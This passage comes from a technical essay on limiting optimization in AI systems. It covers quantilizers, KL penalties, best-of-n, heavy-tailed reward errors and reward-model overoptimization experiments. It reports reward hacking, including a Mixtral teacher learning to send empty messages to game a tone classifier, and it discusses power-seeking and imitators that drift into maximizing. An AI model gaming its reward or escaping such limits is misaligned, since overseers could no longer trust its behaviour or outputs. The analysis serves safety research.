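The second step depends on costs never being negative. Suppose that half of all ordinary actions have a hidden cost of 1,000 and the other half a hidden benefit of 1,000. The average cost is zero, but if the costly half scores higher on the proxy, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 picks only from that half and has an expected cost of 1,000. This could happen if small actions have large and distant consequences, some good and some bad. MIRI lists such cases among those where quantilizers do badly. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*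 (Carey, 2019) shows that if hidden costs and benefits are both unlimited, only exact imitation of the base has any guarantee.

### Why no other rule has a better guarantee

Taylor also proved that quantilizers are the best choice for designers who know only that costs are never negative and average at most k under the base distribution. In the proof, an opponent sees the designers' rule and then assigns the costs.

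For any rule for choosing actions, let t be the largest factor by which it raises an action's probability relative to the base, and let a be that action. If the base takes a one time in a thousand and the rule takes it one time in fifty, then t = 20. The opponent puts all the cost on a, setting it at k/b(a). The average cost is then exactly k under the base, as required, and t × k under the rule. No other placement of the costs gives the rule a higher average, for the same reason that the quantilizer's bound holds, so t × k is the rule's worst case.

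Designers who can tolerate a worst case of 10k must keep every action's probability to at most ten times its base probability. Within that limit, they get the highest proxy score by giving the best-scoring action all the probability allowed, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. The result is a quantilizer with q = 0.1. For any worst case they choose, some quantilizer achieves the highest proxy score compatible with it. If a rule takes an action that the base never takes, t and the rule's worst case are both infinite.

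The theorem applies to people who have very little information. Someone who knows that a particular action is harmful can do better by forbidding it. The theorem also doesn't determine which q to use. For some problems the best q is 1, which means the system should only imitate.

### A thousand actions

Suppose a system can take any of 1,000 actions, all equally likely under the base distribution, with proxy scores of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 1,000. The top-scoring action has a hidden harm of 1,000, and the others have none.

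| Rule | Actions it chooses among | Average proxy score | Expected cost | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | 1,000 | 500.5 | 1 | 499.5 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 100 | 950.5 | 10 | 940.5 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 10 | 995.5 | 100 | 895.5 |
| Maximizer | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

Expected cost rises by exactly the factor 1/q here, because all the cost is on the top-scoring actions, where an adversary would put it. Lowering q from 1 to 0.1 adds 450 points to the expected score and 9 to the expected cost, while lowering it further to 0.01 adds only 45 to the score and 90 to the cost. The best quantilizer picks among the top 45 actions and has an average true value of about 956.

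In this example, the amount of optimization has an optimum in Bateson's sense, even though more true value is always better. A little selection helps a great deal, but too much is ruinous because the highest-scoring action is the harmful one. If the lowest-scoring action were the harmful one instead, a maximizer would never choose it and would do better than any quantilizer. Taylor's theorem bounds a quantilizer's expected harm even if the top-scoring actions are harmful, but it doesn't show that they are.

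Another argument is needed to show when costs are concentrated among the highest-ranked actions. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) establishes conditions under which a sufficiently capable system causes a catastrophe by pursuing a fixed objective, while simple or random behaviour is safe. Under these conditions, limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount averts the catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes, much as the right choice of q does in the table.

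The table describes a single choice, and the risk grows with repetition. At q = 0.1 the system has a 1% chance of taking the costly action each time. Over 100 independent choices, its chance of taking it at least once is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, compared with about 9.5% under the base distribution. The expected cost is still only ten times as high, 1,000 instead of 100, but that may not be reassuring if nobody could recover from the harm.

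The tenfold limit can also fail altogether if harm comes from a combination of choices. At q = 0.1, two choices can make a particular pair of actions 100 times as likely as under the base, and ten choices can make a particular sequence ten billion times as likely. Taylor imagined a trading system that buys or sells one share a minute, while another computer records the trades as ones and zeros and runs the result as a program after a million minutes. Even if each trade is at most twice as likely as under the base, the sequence could form a dangerous program that random trading would almost certainly never produce. The limit on single trades does not prevent this, although Taylor did not expect a quantilizer to do it, since it would judge each trade separately.

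Designers can restore the guarantee by ranking whole plans and picking one from the top tenth, but the system then performs worse. Among all possible sequences of 100 choices from the thousand actions, the top tenth average only about 551 per choice. A system that picks from the top tenth of actions each time averages 950.5. High and low scores largely cancel out in a long random sequence, so even the better sequences consist mostly of mediocre choices.

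### The nutrient curve under a quantilizer

The nutrient curve from the biological evidence, V(x) = 10x − x², makes a useful test because its true value is known. Suppose that a system ranks doses by size, so its proxy is U = x, and that its base distribution is uniform from 0 to 10. A quantilizer then picks a dose at random between 10 − 10q and 10. Averaging V over this range gives

average V = 50q − (100/3)q²

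which is 16.7 at q = 1, peaks at 18.75 when q = 0.75, and falls to zero for the maximizer. The second row of the next table shows these results, and the other rows show what happens if the base distribution covers only the lower or the upper half of the doses.

| Base doses | Base itself (q = 1) | q = 0.75 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.2 | Maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 16.7 | 20.3 | 22.9 | 24.7 | 25 |
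| 0 to 10 | 16.7 | 18.75 | 16.7 | 8.7 | 0 |
| 5 to 10 | 16.7 | 14.1 | 10.4 | 4.7 | 0 |

All three bases do equally well by themselves, but the best amount of optimization differs greatly among them. If people have only ever given doses below the optimum, larger doses are better throughout the range and the system should maximize. If people already give too much, any selection for larger doses does harm. Moderation is best only in the middle row, and even there the best quantilizer gets 18.75, while a farmer who knows V gets 25.

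Finding the best q for the middle row requires knowing the curve, and someone who knew the curve would simply feed 5 units. But a farmer who knows less can still use the guarantee to choose q. Suppose he knows that the first units of the nutrient are worth 10 each and uses 10x as his proxy, as if every unit were worth that much. The hidden cost is then 10x − V, which equals x², and its average under the base is 33.3. If he knows that average but not the shape of the curve, he can choose q to maximize the guaranteed value, 100 − 50q − 33.3/q. This gives q = 0.82 and a guarantee of 18.3. The actual average at that q is 18.6, close to the best that any quantilizer can do.

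The guarantee is close to the farmer's actual result here, but it is often much lower. At q = 0.5, for example, the guarantee is only 8.3, while the actual average is 16.7. The farmer also needed to know a number, 33.3, whose equivalent few designers of AI systems could supply.

### Safety borrowed from the base distribution

A fair criticism of quantilization is that its safety depends mostly on the base distribution. *Embedded Agency* asks where a trusted distribution would come from, and how anyone would estimate its average error or decide how much risk to accept. If ordinary human behaviour causes a particular disaster one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 might cause it one time in ten thousand. Whether that is tolerable depends on how bad the disaster is and how many choices the system makes.

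The choice of base matters just as much for a system's tendency to acquire power. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) analyses quantilizers, among other decision rules, using a base that treats all outcomes as equally likely and so reflects no human restraint. If most of the outcomes a system can reach require it to gain resources or avoid being switched off, a random high-scoring outcome will probably require this too.

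Defenders can reply that the method is meant to borrow safety. It is hard to list everything a powerful system must not do, but there are plenty of examples of people doing ordinary work without catastrophe. The optimality theorem shows that no other rule makes better use of this kind of information for someone who has nothing else. Taylor also suggested limiting the guarantee to one restricted domain, so that a system could have a large effect on its task but a small one in that domain.

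But the same ceiling applies to good actions. If a human researcher would find a certain cure one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would find it at most one time in ten thousand, however high it ranks the cure. Its users will therefore be tempted to lower q. *Embedded Agency* cautions that each reduction may seem to improve performance while the risk grows, until the system fails, possibly without warning.

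Armstrong's objection applies less strongly to quantilizers than to satisficers. Building a maximizer is a good way to reach a threshold, but not a good way to pick at random from the top tenth of what people do. MIRI argues that if people would rarely hand their decisions to a maximizer, a quantilizer will rarely do so either. This depends on whose behaviour the base distribution describes. Most stock traders have probably never built a powerful optimizer, but a distribution drawn from the work of AI engineers would include many cases of building one. Even if a quantilizer is unlikely to build a maximizer, that does not give it a reason to refuse. *Embedded Agency* notes that a quantilizer has no particular reason to preserve its own method of choosing when it improves itself or builds a successor.

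### A maximizer with a few bits

A 2021 LessWrong post by itaibn0 argues that a quantilizer is, for practical purposes, a maximizer whose output is limited to log₂(1/q) bits. That is about 3.3 bits for q = 0.1 and 6.6 bits for q = 0.01.

This is because a maximizer that may send only ten bits can name any strategy on a list of 1,024 drawn at random from the base distribution, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. It names the best, which will typically be around the top 1/1,024 of all strategies. So ten bits of free choice raise the score about as much as a quantilizer with q = 1/1,024 does. The argument also works in reverse if the base distribution favours short computer programs. A ten-bit program then has a base probability of very roughly 1/1,024, so a quantilizer with a slightly smaller q will find the best such program and run it. MIRI's researchers had already considered restricting what an AI system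 can output and were not satisfied with that approach, and itaibn0 concluded that quantilizers fail too.

The calculation measures well how much selection a quantilizer applies, but the conclusion depends on a base distribution of computer programs, some of which are short and dangerous. If the base consists of human actions, 3.3 bits of selection are applied to things people do, which very rarely include launching a hostile program. The limited maximizer is also safer than the comparison suggests. If it can only pick the best of ten random draws from the base, its chance of taking any given action is at most ten times the base probability, because the action must first appear among the draws. It therefore has the same tenfold limit on expected harm as a quantilizer with q = 0.1.

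The same quantity in nats is the quantilizer's KL divergence from its base. Leaving aside any action at the cut-off, every action it takes is 1/q times as likely as under the base, so the average log ratio is ln(1/q), or 2.3 nats for q = 0.1. Taylor's guarantee depends on a limit on how much more likely any single action can become, and a KL divergence of 2.3 nats does not provide one. KL divergence is an average over everything a system does, so a different system could have the same divergence while making one very rare action thousands of times as likely.

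## What can be proved about the KL penalty

A KL penalty does not limit how much more likely a single action can become, so theorems about it need more conditions than Taylor's guarantee for quantilizers. These theorems depend on how large the proxy's errors can get and on whether the base policy is a trusted person or only a model of one.

### The objective and its solution

Let π(a) be the probability that the system takes action a, and π₀(a) the probability under the base policy. Training with a KL penalty looks for the π that maximizes

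E[U] − β·KL(π‖π₀), where KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(a)·ln(π(a)/π₀(a))

E[U] is the average proxy score, and β is the price of each nat of divergence. The best policy is

π*(a) = π₀(a)·exp(U(a)/β)/Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof is short:

1. Rearranging the formula gives U(a) = β·ln(π*(a)/π₀(a)) + β·ln Z.
2. After substituting this into the objective, the terms with π₀ cancel and leave β·ln Z − β·KL(π‖π*).
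3. Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is zero when two policies are identical and positive otherwise. The objective is therefore highest when π = π*.

Each extra point of proxy score multiplies an action's odds relative to the alternatives by exp(1/β), which is 2.7 at β = 1 and 7.4 at β = 0.5.

The solution has the same form as Bayes' rule, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. The base policy is the prior, and exp(U/β) is the evidence. Suppose a language model writes text A 60% of the time and text B 40% of the time, and a classifier gives A a 50% chance of being inoffensive and B a 100% chance. If U is the logarithm of that chance and β = 1, multiplying the prior by the evidence gives 0.3 for A and 0.4 for B. Dividing each by their sum shows that the new model should write A 43% of the time and B 57%. An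 observer should assign the same probabilities to A and B after learning that the original model had written something inoffensive.

Without the penalty, the best policy would write B every time. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and note that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. The penalty is therefore useful even when the proxy is perfect, so its popularity is weak evidence that it protects against bad proxies.

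The Bayesian reading also doesn't improve the evidence. Setting β to 0.5 squares each factor, which amounts to counting the same evidence twice, and setting it near zero amounts to counting that evidence many times. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that language models can exploit a reward model's flaws, and that their view offers little guidance on settings such as β.

Uncertainty about the reward raises a further problem. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, showed that if an answer's reward follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, Bayesian updating treats the answer as if its reward were μ + σ²/2β, so uncertainty counts in its favour. At β = 0.5, an answer with a mean reward of 2.5 and σ = 1 counts as 3.5 and beats one that is certain to earn 3. In their pessimistic alternative, an adversary picks the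 reward but is penalised for departing from the evidence. This gives μ − σ²/2β, so the uncertain answer counts as 1.5 and loses. Pessimism seems the better choice for anyone worried about reward hacking, provided that σ reflects how wrong the reward might be.

### Three methods on one scale

KL divergence makes it possible to compare the penalty with a quantilizer and with best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. A quantilizer's divergence is ln(1/q), or 4.6 nats at q = 0.01. For best-of-n, the divergence is about ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 1.4 nats for n = 10 and 3.6 for n = 100.

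Researchers had treated the formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n as exact, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model that gives two answers equally often. As n grows, the better answer soon becomes almost certain and the true divergence levels off near ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula keeps growing. The formula is nearly exact when each answer is so improbable that n draws are unlikely to include the same one twice, as is usual with long texts.

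*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) shows that best-of-n multiplies an answer's probability by exactly n·F^(n−1), where F is the share of the base policy's answers that score no higher. This factor is close to its maximum of n only for answers near the top of the ranking.

The three methods behave differently in the system with a thousand equally likely actions, where the top-scoring action does a hidden harm of 1,000. The settings below give all three the same average proxy score.

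| Method | Average proxy score | KL from base (nats) | Increase in probability of harmful action | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 950.5 | 2.30 | 10 times | 940.5 |
| Best of 19 | 950.5 | 2.00 | 18.8 times | 931.7 |
| KL penalty, β = 50 | 950.5 | 2.00 | 19.8 times | 930.7 |

The KL penalty reaches this score with the smallest possible divergence, and best-of-19 comes very close to that minimum. The quantilizer reaches the same score with the lowest ceiling on any single action. The ceiling matters more in this example because all the harm comes from one action at the top of the ranking.

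### An average, not a worst case

Suppose that the base policy takes some harmful action one time in a million. If a system takes it 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like the base, its divergence is

0.01 × ln(0.01/0.000001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999999) ≈ 0.092 − 0.010 = 0.082 nats

The harmful action is now ten thousand times as likely, but the KL divergence is only 0.08 nats. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a KL divergence of 4.6 nats, more than fifty times as much, yet it takes the harmful action at most one time in 10,000. A system constrained only to stay within 4.6 nats could take the action about 38% of the time.

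Whether a KL-regularized system would do this depends on the scores. For the harmful action's probability to rise from one in a million to 1%, it has to outscore ordinary actions by about 9.2β, which is less than one point at β = 0.1. If the proxy's scores can only run from 0 to 1, the penalty has its own ceiling, because no action can become more than exp(1/β) times as likely. That ceiling is about 22,000 at β = 0.1. Lowering it to ten requires a β of 0.43, and then a perfect score improves an action's odds against one that scores 0 only tenfold.

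### The nutrient curve under a KL penalty

On the nutrient curve, V(x) = 10x − x², optimizing with the KL penalty can do worse than not optimizing. Suppose again that the proxy is the size of the dose, so U = x. If the base policy picks doses uniformly from a range, the penalized optimum gives each dose in that range a probability proportional to exp(x/β). The table shows the average true value when the range is 0 to 10 and when it is 0 to 8.

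| β | Base doses 0 to 10 | Base doses 0 to 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite (base itself) | 16.7 | 18.7 |
| 5 | 15.7 | 20.3 |
| 2 | 12.3 | 20.9 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 20.0 |
| Approaching 0 (maximizer) | 0 | 16 |

With doses from 0 to 10, the penalized system does worse than the base at every finite β because the base is already centred on the peak. Doses of 5 − d and 5 + d are equally good, and the system multiplies their weights by exp(−d/β) and exp(d/β), apart from a factor common to all doses. The sum of these two multipliers grows with d, so some weight moves from doses near the peak to doses far from it. A quantilizer with q = 0.75 gets 18.75 from the same base because it drops the lowest doses without favouring the highest of those that remain.

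The base policy that stops at 8 has an average dose of 4, which is below the optimum, so moderate pressure towards larger doses helps. In general, a little pressure raises the true value if the proxy and the true value are positively correlated under the base policy, and lowers it if they are negatively correlated. For doses from 0 to 10, the correlation is zero. So a mild optimizer isn't necessarily better than its base policy, even when the true value has an optimum.

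Marklund and colleagues proved a more encouraging result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. However few bits of information the designers can convey about what they want, optimizing some proxy within that limit, with some finite pressure under a KL penalty, does better than the best policy chosen without any information. The only condition is that policies which look equally good beforehand sometimes turn out not to be. But the theorem guarantees only that a suitable proxy exists. For example, dose size is not a suitable proxy for a farmer whose doses already centre on the best one.

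### Errors with heavy tails

The error in a dose between 0 and 10 has an upper limit, but in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied proxies whose errors have none. They define the proxy as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error, and find that the result depends on how quickly extreme values of X become rare. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as that of financial returns, the probability of a value above t falls more slowly than any exponential curve as t increases. In a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal, it falls at least as fast as some exponential curve.

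Suppose the base policy has a 1/t² chance of a proxy score above t, for any t above 1. Its average score is then 2. Scores above 1,000 occur one time in a million and average 2,000. Raising their probability to 1% produces a KL divergence of 0.08 nats, as before, and adds about 20 to the average score. Scores above a million occur one time in a trillion and average two million. Raising their probability to 0.1% adds about 2,000 to the average score, with a divergence of only 0.02 nats. By raising the probability of even higher scores instead, a system can reach any average score with arbitrarily little divergence.

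This doesn't work with a light tail. If the chance of a score above t is e⁻ᵗ, making scores above 1,000 occur 1% of the time adds only about 10 to the average and raises the KL divergence by 9.9 nats.

Kwa and colleagues proved that the trick works for every heavy-tailed distribution with a finite average. They extended the proof to language models, which build a text one token at a time and receive a reward for the finished text. If the true value is light-tailed, a policy so close to the base cannot have a much higher true value than the base. The proxy score can therefore grow without limit while the true value stays where it was. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", though the name is a little misleading, because the optimization achieves nothing but need not do damage.

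The formula for the best policy also breaks down, because Z, the base policy's average of exp(U/β), is infinite at every β if U is heavy-tailed. But a proof that such policies exist does not show that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that, with a fixed β, the score and the divergence would both keep growing, which might allow the true value to grow too. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence near a fixed target. Once the divergence reaches that target, the system can still raise its score by making rare hacks more extreme, and it can keep the divergence near the target by letting the quality of its ordinary answers slip.

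A bounded reward prevents the problem but can create another. If a stock-trading system's reward stops changing once gains or losses pass some point, the system has no incentive to keep a large loss from becoming ruinous.

### When more optimization is always better

Light-tailed errors can have the opposite result. Suppose that, under the base policy, V and X are independent and each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The penalized optimum then has an average proxy score of 2/β and an average true value of 1/β, so lowering β always raises the true value, by half as much as it raises the proxy score. Kwa and colleagues proved more generally that if the true value has no upper limit, and V and X are independent and light-tailed, the average true value grows without limit as β approaches zero. An imperfect proxy therefore need not cause over-optimization, and under these conditions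 there is no optimal amount of optimization pressure.

The same split between light-tailed and heavy-tailed error appears without a KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues also considered a system that picks at random among actions whose proxy score exceeds a threshold, as some satisficers do and as a quantilizer does in effect. If the error is independent and has a sufficiently light tail, the true value can grow without limit as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the true value's, the average true value falls back to that of the base policy, because a very high score nearly always comes from a very large error and so carries almost no information about the true value. Taylor's bound on harm still applies to a quantilizer in this case, but lowering q eventually stops improving the average true value.

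Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, to find out which case applies to real reward models. They used each to score 30,000 random token strings, and also used the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. Most of the scores looked roughly normally distributed, and so light-tailed, but the larger model's scores for random strings were ambiguous.

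They also searched for strings with unusually high rewards. The best one scored about 2.2, compared with an average of 0.3, but it was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, so it cannot rule out rare, enormous errors. The scores of a finite set of strings cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict sense, but they can come close enough to cause the same trouble.

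### When the error depends on the true value

The weakest assumption in the favourable theorems is probably that error is independent of quality. An example from Kwa and colleagues shows how much depends on it. Essay quality follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The examiner marks very good and very bad essays exactly, but makes large random errors, with a standard deviation of 2, on essays within one standard deviation of the average. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Yet the highest marks go almost entirely to middling essays, because a lucky error of seven points is far more common than an essay of quality 8.

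El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also found that the tail of the error is critical. They distinguished a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which over-optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption that the goal and the error are independent. If the two are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, raising the proxy still raises the goal without limit. But they also constructed a heavy-tailed case in which large errors tend to accompany low values of the goal, and the goal falls to its minimum as the proxy rises. In that case, the goal falls faster when the error's tail is less heavy, so the tail alone does not determine how bad the outcome will be.

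Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence between error and true value also explains why experimenters have seen over-optimization with reward models that appear light-tailed. Answers whose scores have large errors may also have features that people dislike, in which case larger errors would come with lower true value.

### Charging more for rare extremes

One response to heavy tails is to replace KL with a measure that is more sensitive to large increases in probability. Rényi divergences are a family of such measures, indexed by order, with KL at order 1. As the order rises, the divergence approaches the logarithm of the largest factor by which any action's probability has grown. A quantilizer limits this factor. Order 2 underlies the chi-squared penalties that some researchers use. At that order, raising the probability of a harm from one in a million to 1% produces a divergence of 4.6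 nats, compared with 0.08 under KL.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that limiting a Rényi divergence of any order above 1 also limits the gain in proxy score, for a broad class of heavy tails. The class excludes power laws such as 1/t². The paper also proves a similar limit for best-of-n. These theorems rule out runaway proxy scores, but they don't show that the true value improves.

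Zhang and colleagues also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on rewards that they had made heavy-tailed by raising them to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping their sign. This changes the size of the rewards but not their order. They judged the results with a stronger reward model that was not used in training. The scores from this stronger model rose and then collapsed under a KL penalty, but typically rose and levelled off under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10.

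The experiment illustrates a weakness of the KL penalty that ranking methods don't have. Raising rewards to the eighth power would not affect a quantilizer or best-of-n, since both use only the order of the options. But Zhang and colleagues had to create the heavy tails, because common reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts.

### Imitating a trusted person

All of these results take the base policy as given. For language models, the base policy is normally a model trained to predict human writing. A policy can stay close to that model and still differ greatly from the people the model imitates, as *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows.

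Suppose a trusted administrator never deletes the backups, an imitator deletes them with probability one in a million, and a trained system behaves exactly like the imitator. The system's divergence from the imitator is zero, and the administrator's is about a millionth of a nat. Yet the system's divergence from the administrator is infinite, because the system sometimes deletes the backups and the administrator never does. If a developer then allows the system 0.08 nats of divergence from the imitator, the system can delete the backups 1% of the time.

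Training an imitator reduces the person's divergence from the imitator, but this purpose requires limiting the imitator's divergence from the person. Training penalizes the imitator heavily for ruling out something the person does, but hardly at all for allowing something the person never does. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) proves a related result, that no method of imitation can guarantee even a finite divergence from the demonstrator when the system can be asked questions absent from its training data.

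Cohen and colleagues prove a more specific result about unprecedented situations. Their imitator is an ideal Bayesian reasoner that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of the person's behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. The proof runs as follows:

1. Take any program that predicts the person well, and choose an event E that has never happened.
2. Write a second program that makes the same predictions until E happens, and after that predicts actions that nearly maximize the proxy.
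3. The second program needs some extra code to recognize E, compute the proxy and search for good actions. If this takes k bits, its initial weight is at least 2⁻ᵏ times that of the first program.
4. Until E happens, the two programs make identical predictions, so no amount of data can change the ratio between their weights.
5. When E happens, the imitator must therefore give some probability to the person becoming a maximizer, and the system can seize on it at a cost of about k bits.

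If k were 20, the second program would have about a millionth of the first one's weight, and switching to it would add about 14 nats of KL divergence. The system would incur this penalty only once and could maximize the proxy from then on, even if the person would never have behaved that way. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have yet to happen, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the simplest of these becomes more complex extraordinarily slowly. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

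The theorem concerns an imitator that nobody can build, and the strength of its result depends on the length of the extra code. Cohen and colleagues expect the code for searching to be short, but a realistic planner might need hundreds of bits or more. The theorem would then matter only if developers allowed a divergence that large. Divergence adds up over everything a system writes, so a system that runs for a long time could well reach that level.

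### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in the language model Mixtral. They had it play both teacher and student in 256-token conversations, then trained the teacher to earn a reward whenever the student's reply had a positive tone. They capped the teacher's total divergence from the original Mixtral at 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others.

The teacher learned to send empty messages because they often drew empty replies, which the tone classifier treated as neutral and gave half of the maximum reward. Empty turns were also short, which left room for more replies. With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher used much of it early to establish the silence, and continuing it then added very little to the KL divergence. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more rewards. With 10 nats, it managed the same strategy only part of the time.

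With a KL budget of 10 nats, a trained model can always do something that the base model does one time in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps answering a student with silence in even one in 22,000 real conversations. If they are right, the trained teacher was further from human behaviour than from Mixtral, as their argument predicts.

GPT-3.5 also compared pairs of transcripts. It chose the original model over the 10-nat teacher 85% of the time, the original model over the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time, and the 10-nat teacher over the 20-nat teacher 82% of the time. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the divergence per token was smaller, but the 10-nat teacher was silent about as often as in shorter conversations and the 20-nat teacher was silent more often. Developers who watch only the average divergence per token could therefore miss a lasting change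 of strategy.

The experiment supports the claim that a reward-trained system can, with only a small KL penalty, push an imitator into simple behaviour that the humans it imitates would avoid. It does not test whether near-maximal reward is itself simple to pursue, because silence, as Cohen and colleagues note, is a simple strategy for reasons unrelated to its high reward.

### An imitator that asks for help

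Cohen and colleagues do not attribute the problem to the choice of KL divergence, and they show that total variation distance would be worse. That distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies assign to the same set of outcomes. A limit of 1% on it would let a system take an action 1% of the time even if the base policy never takes it. Any finite limit on KL divergence would rule that action out.

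The proposed remedy is a different base policy, an imitator that keeps several plausible explanations of the person's behaviour and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose three explanations give deleting the backups probabilities of 0%, 1% and 2%, and running a routine check 90%, 85% and 80%. The imitator then gives deletion 0% and the routine check 80%. Its probabilities now add up to less than 1, and it asks a human for help with the remaining probability.

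If the true explanation is among those that the imitator keeps, no action has a higher probability under the imitator than under the person. A system's divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the person, so limiting its divergence from the imitator also limits its divergence from the person. Cohen and colleagues can make the chance of losing the true explanation as small as they like by keeping more explanations, but the imitator then asks for help more often. An earlier theorem shows that the probability of asking tends to zero over time.

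Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version. A group of separately trained models could stand in for the explanations, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because all the models might miss the same thing. They also accept that a system tied this closely to human behaviour may never perform as well as a superhuman system could.

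## Experiments on limiting optimization

Whether a proxy leads to over-optimization depends on its errors, and nobody can work out a trained network's errors in advance. By 2022, developers had seen over-optimization when training language models on the scores of a reward model, a network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer people will prefer. Nobody had measured over-optimization carefully, because that would have taken too many human judgments.

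### The over-optimization curve

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) of OpenAI replaced human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. Because the gold model could easily score any number of answers, they could track both the proxy score and the gold score as optimization went on.

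They optimized against each proxy by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts a model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. They then plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, and found that these formulas fitted:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

R is the gain in gold score over the base policy. The constants α and β are fitted to the curve, so β here is unrelated to the strength of a KL penalty. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the peak would be at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4 nats, which requires about 148 samples. The gain would reach zero at 16 nats, which requires about 24 million samples.

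Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then predicted new results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats) well. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits results from methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model, when GPT-4's judgments stand in for the gold score. A parabola in d fitted those results about as well, so the evidence is stronger for the hump than for its exact shape.

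Larger proxies had lower values of β for both methods, so their peaks came later and were higher. More training data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimization but reached its peak at nearly the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning took far more KL divergence than best-of-n to improve the answers, and also to make them worse. A KL limit that suits one method may therefore be much too loose or too tight for the other.

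### How far the curve resembles a nutrient's

With α = 10 and β = 1, the best-of-n formula becomes 10d − d², the same as the example curve for a nutrient, with d in place of the dose. In both cases a moderate amount does the most good, and a large enough amount is worse than none. This is the closest AI experiments come to Bateson's claim.

But this optimum depends on the proxy. A chick's best level of calcium depends on its biology, whereas the best amount of optimization changes whenever developers train a better reward model. With a perfect reward model, more optimization would not lower the gold score. The gold score itself has no level beyond which more is worse, and neither does a pupil's understanding.

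More optimization always helps when a proxy's errors are independent of quality and normally distributed, so the fall also shows that this proxy's errors did not meet both conditions. Gao and colleagues suspect that most of the fall comes from answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. They give the example of a reward model trained on data in which longer answers are always better, which would keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. In other experiments, they had seen optimized models write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones. Bateson's principle fits this case closely, because length has an optimum and the reward model treats it as a monotone value. The principle fits less well if a reward model rewards a confident tone as if it were accuracy, because accuracy does not become toxic above some level.

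Gao and colleagues varied the strength of the popular KL penalty in reinforcement learning and found that the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved from the base policy. At any given distance, a penalty raised the proxy score without measurably raising the gold score, so its effect on the gold score was the same as stopping the training early. They warned that this result might depend on their training settings. They ran all their other reinforcement learning experiments without a penalty.

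Gao and colleagues also calculated the possible effect of stopping at intervals to collect new comparisons and train a new reward model. If the constants stayed the same, k rounds would add β·d·ln k to the gain, and the peak would be k times as far away and k times as high. The formula must fail for large k, and they did not test it. Still, this procedure resembles Bateson's self-correcting circuits more than early stopping does, because the consequences of optimization feed back into the score.

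### Quantilizers against imitators

Taylor's guarantee for quantilizers assumes that hidden costs are never negative, and Carey worked out how much of it holds under other assumptions. Let I be the unmeasured reward, V − U, which is negative where the proxy overstates an action's value and positive where the proxy understates it. As before, the designers know that the average of I under the base distribution is at least −k. How they should proceed depends on what else they know.

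| Known limit on I | Rule with the best guarantee | Guaranteed average true value |
|---|---|---|
| Never above c | Quantilizer | Its average proxy score − k/q − c(1 − q)/q |
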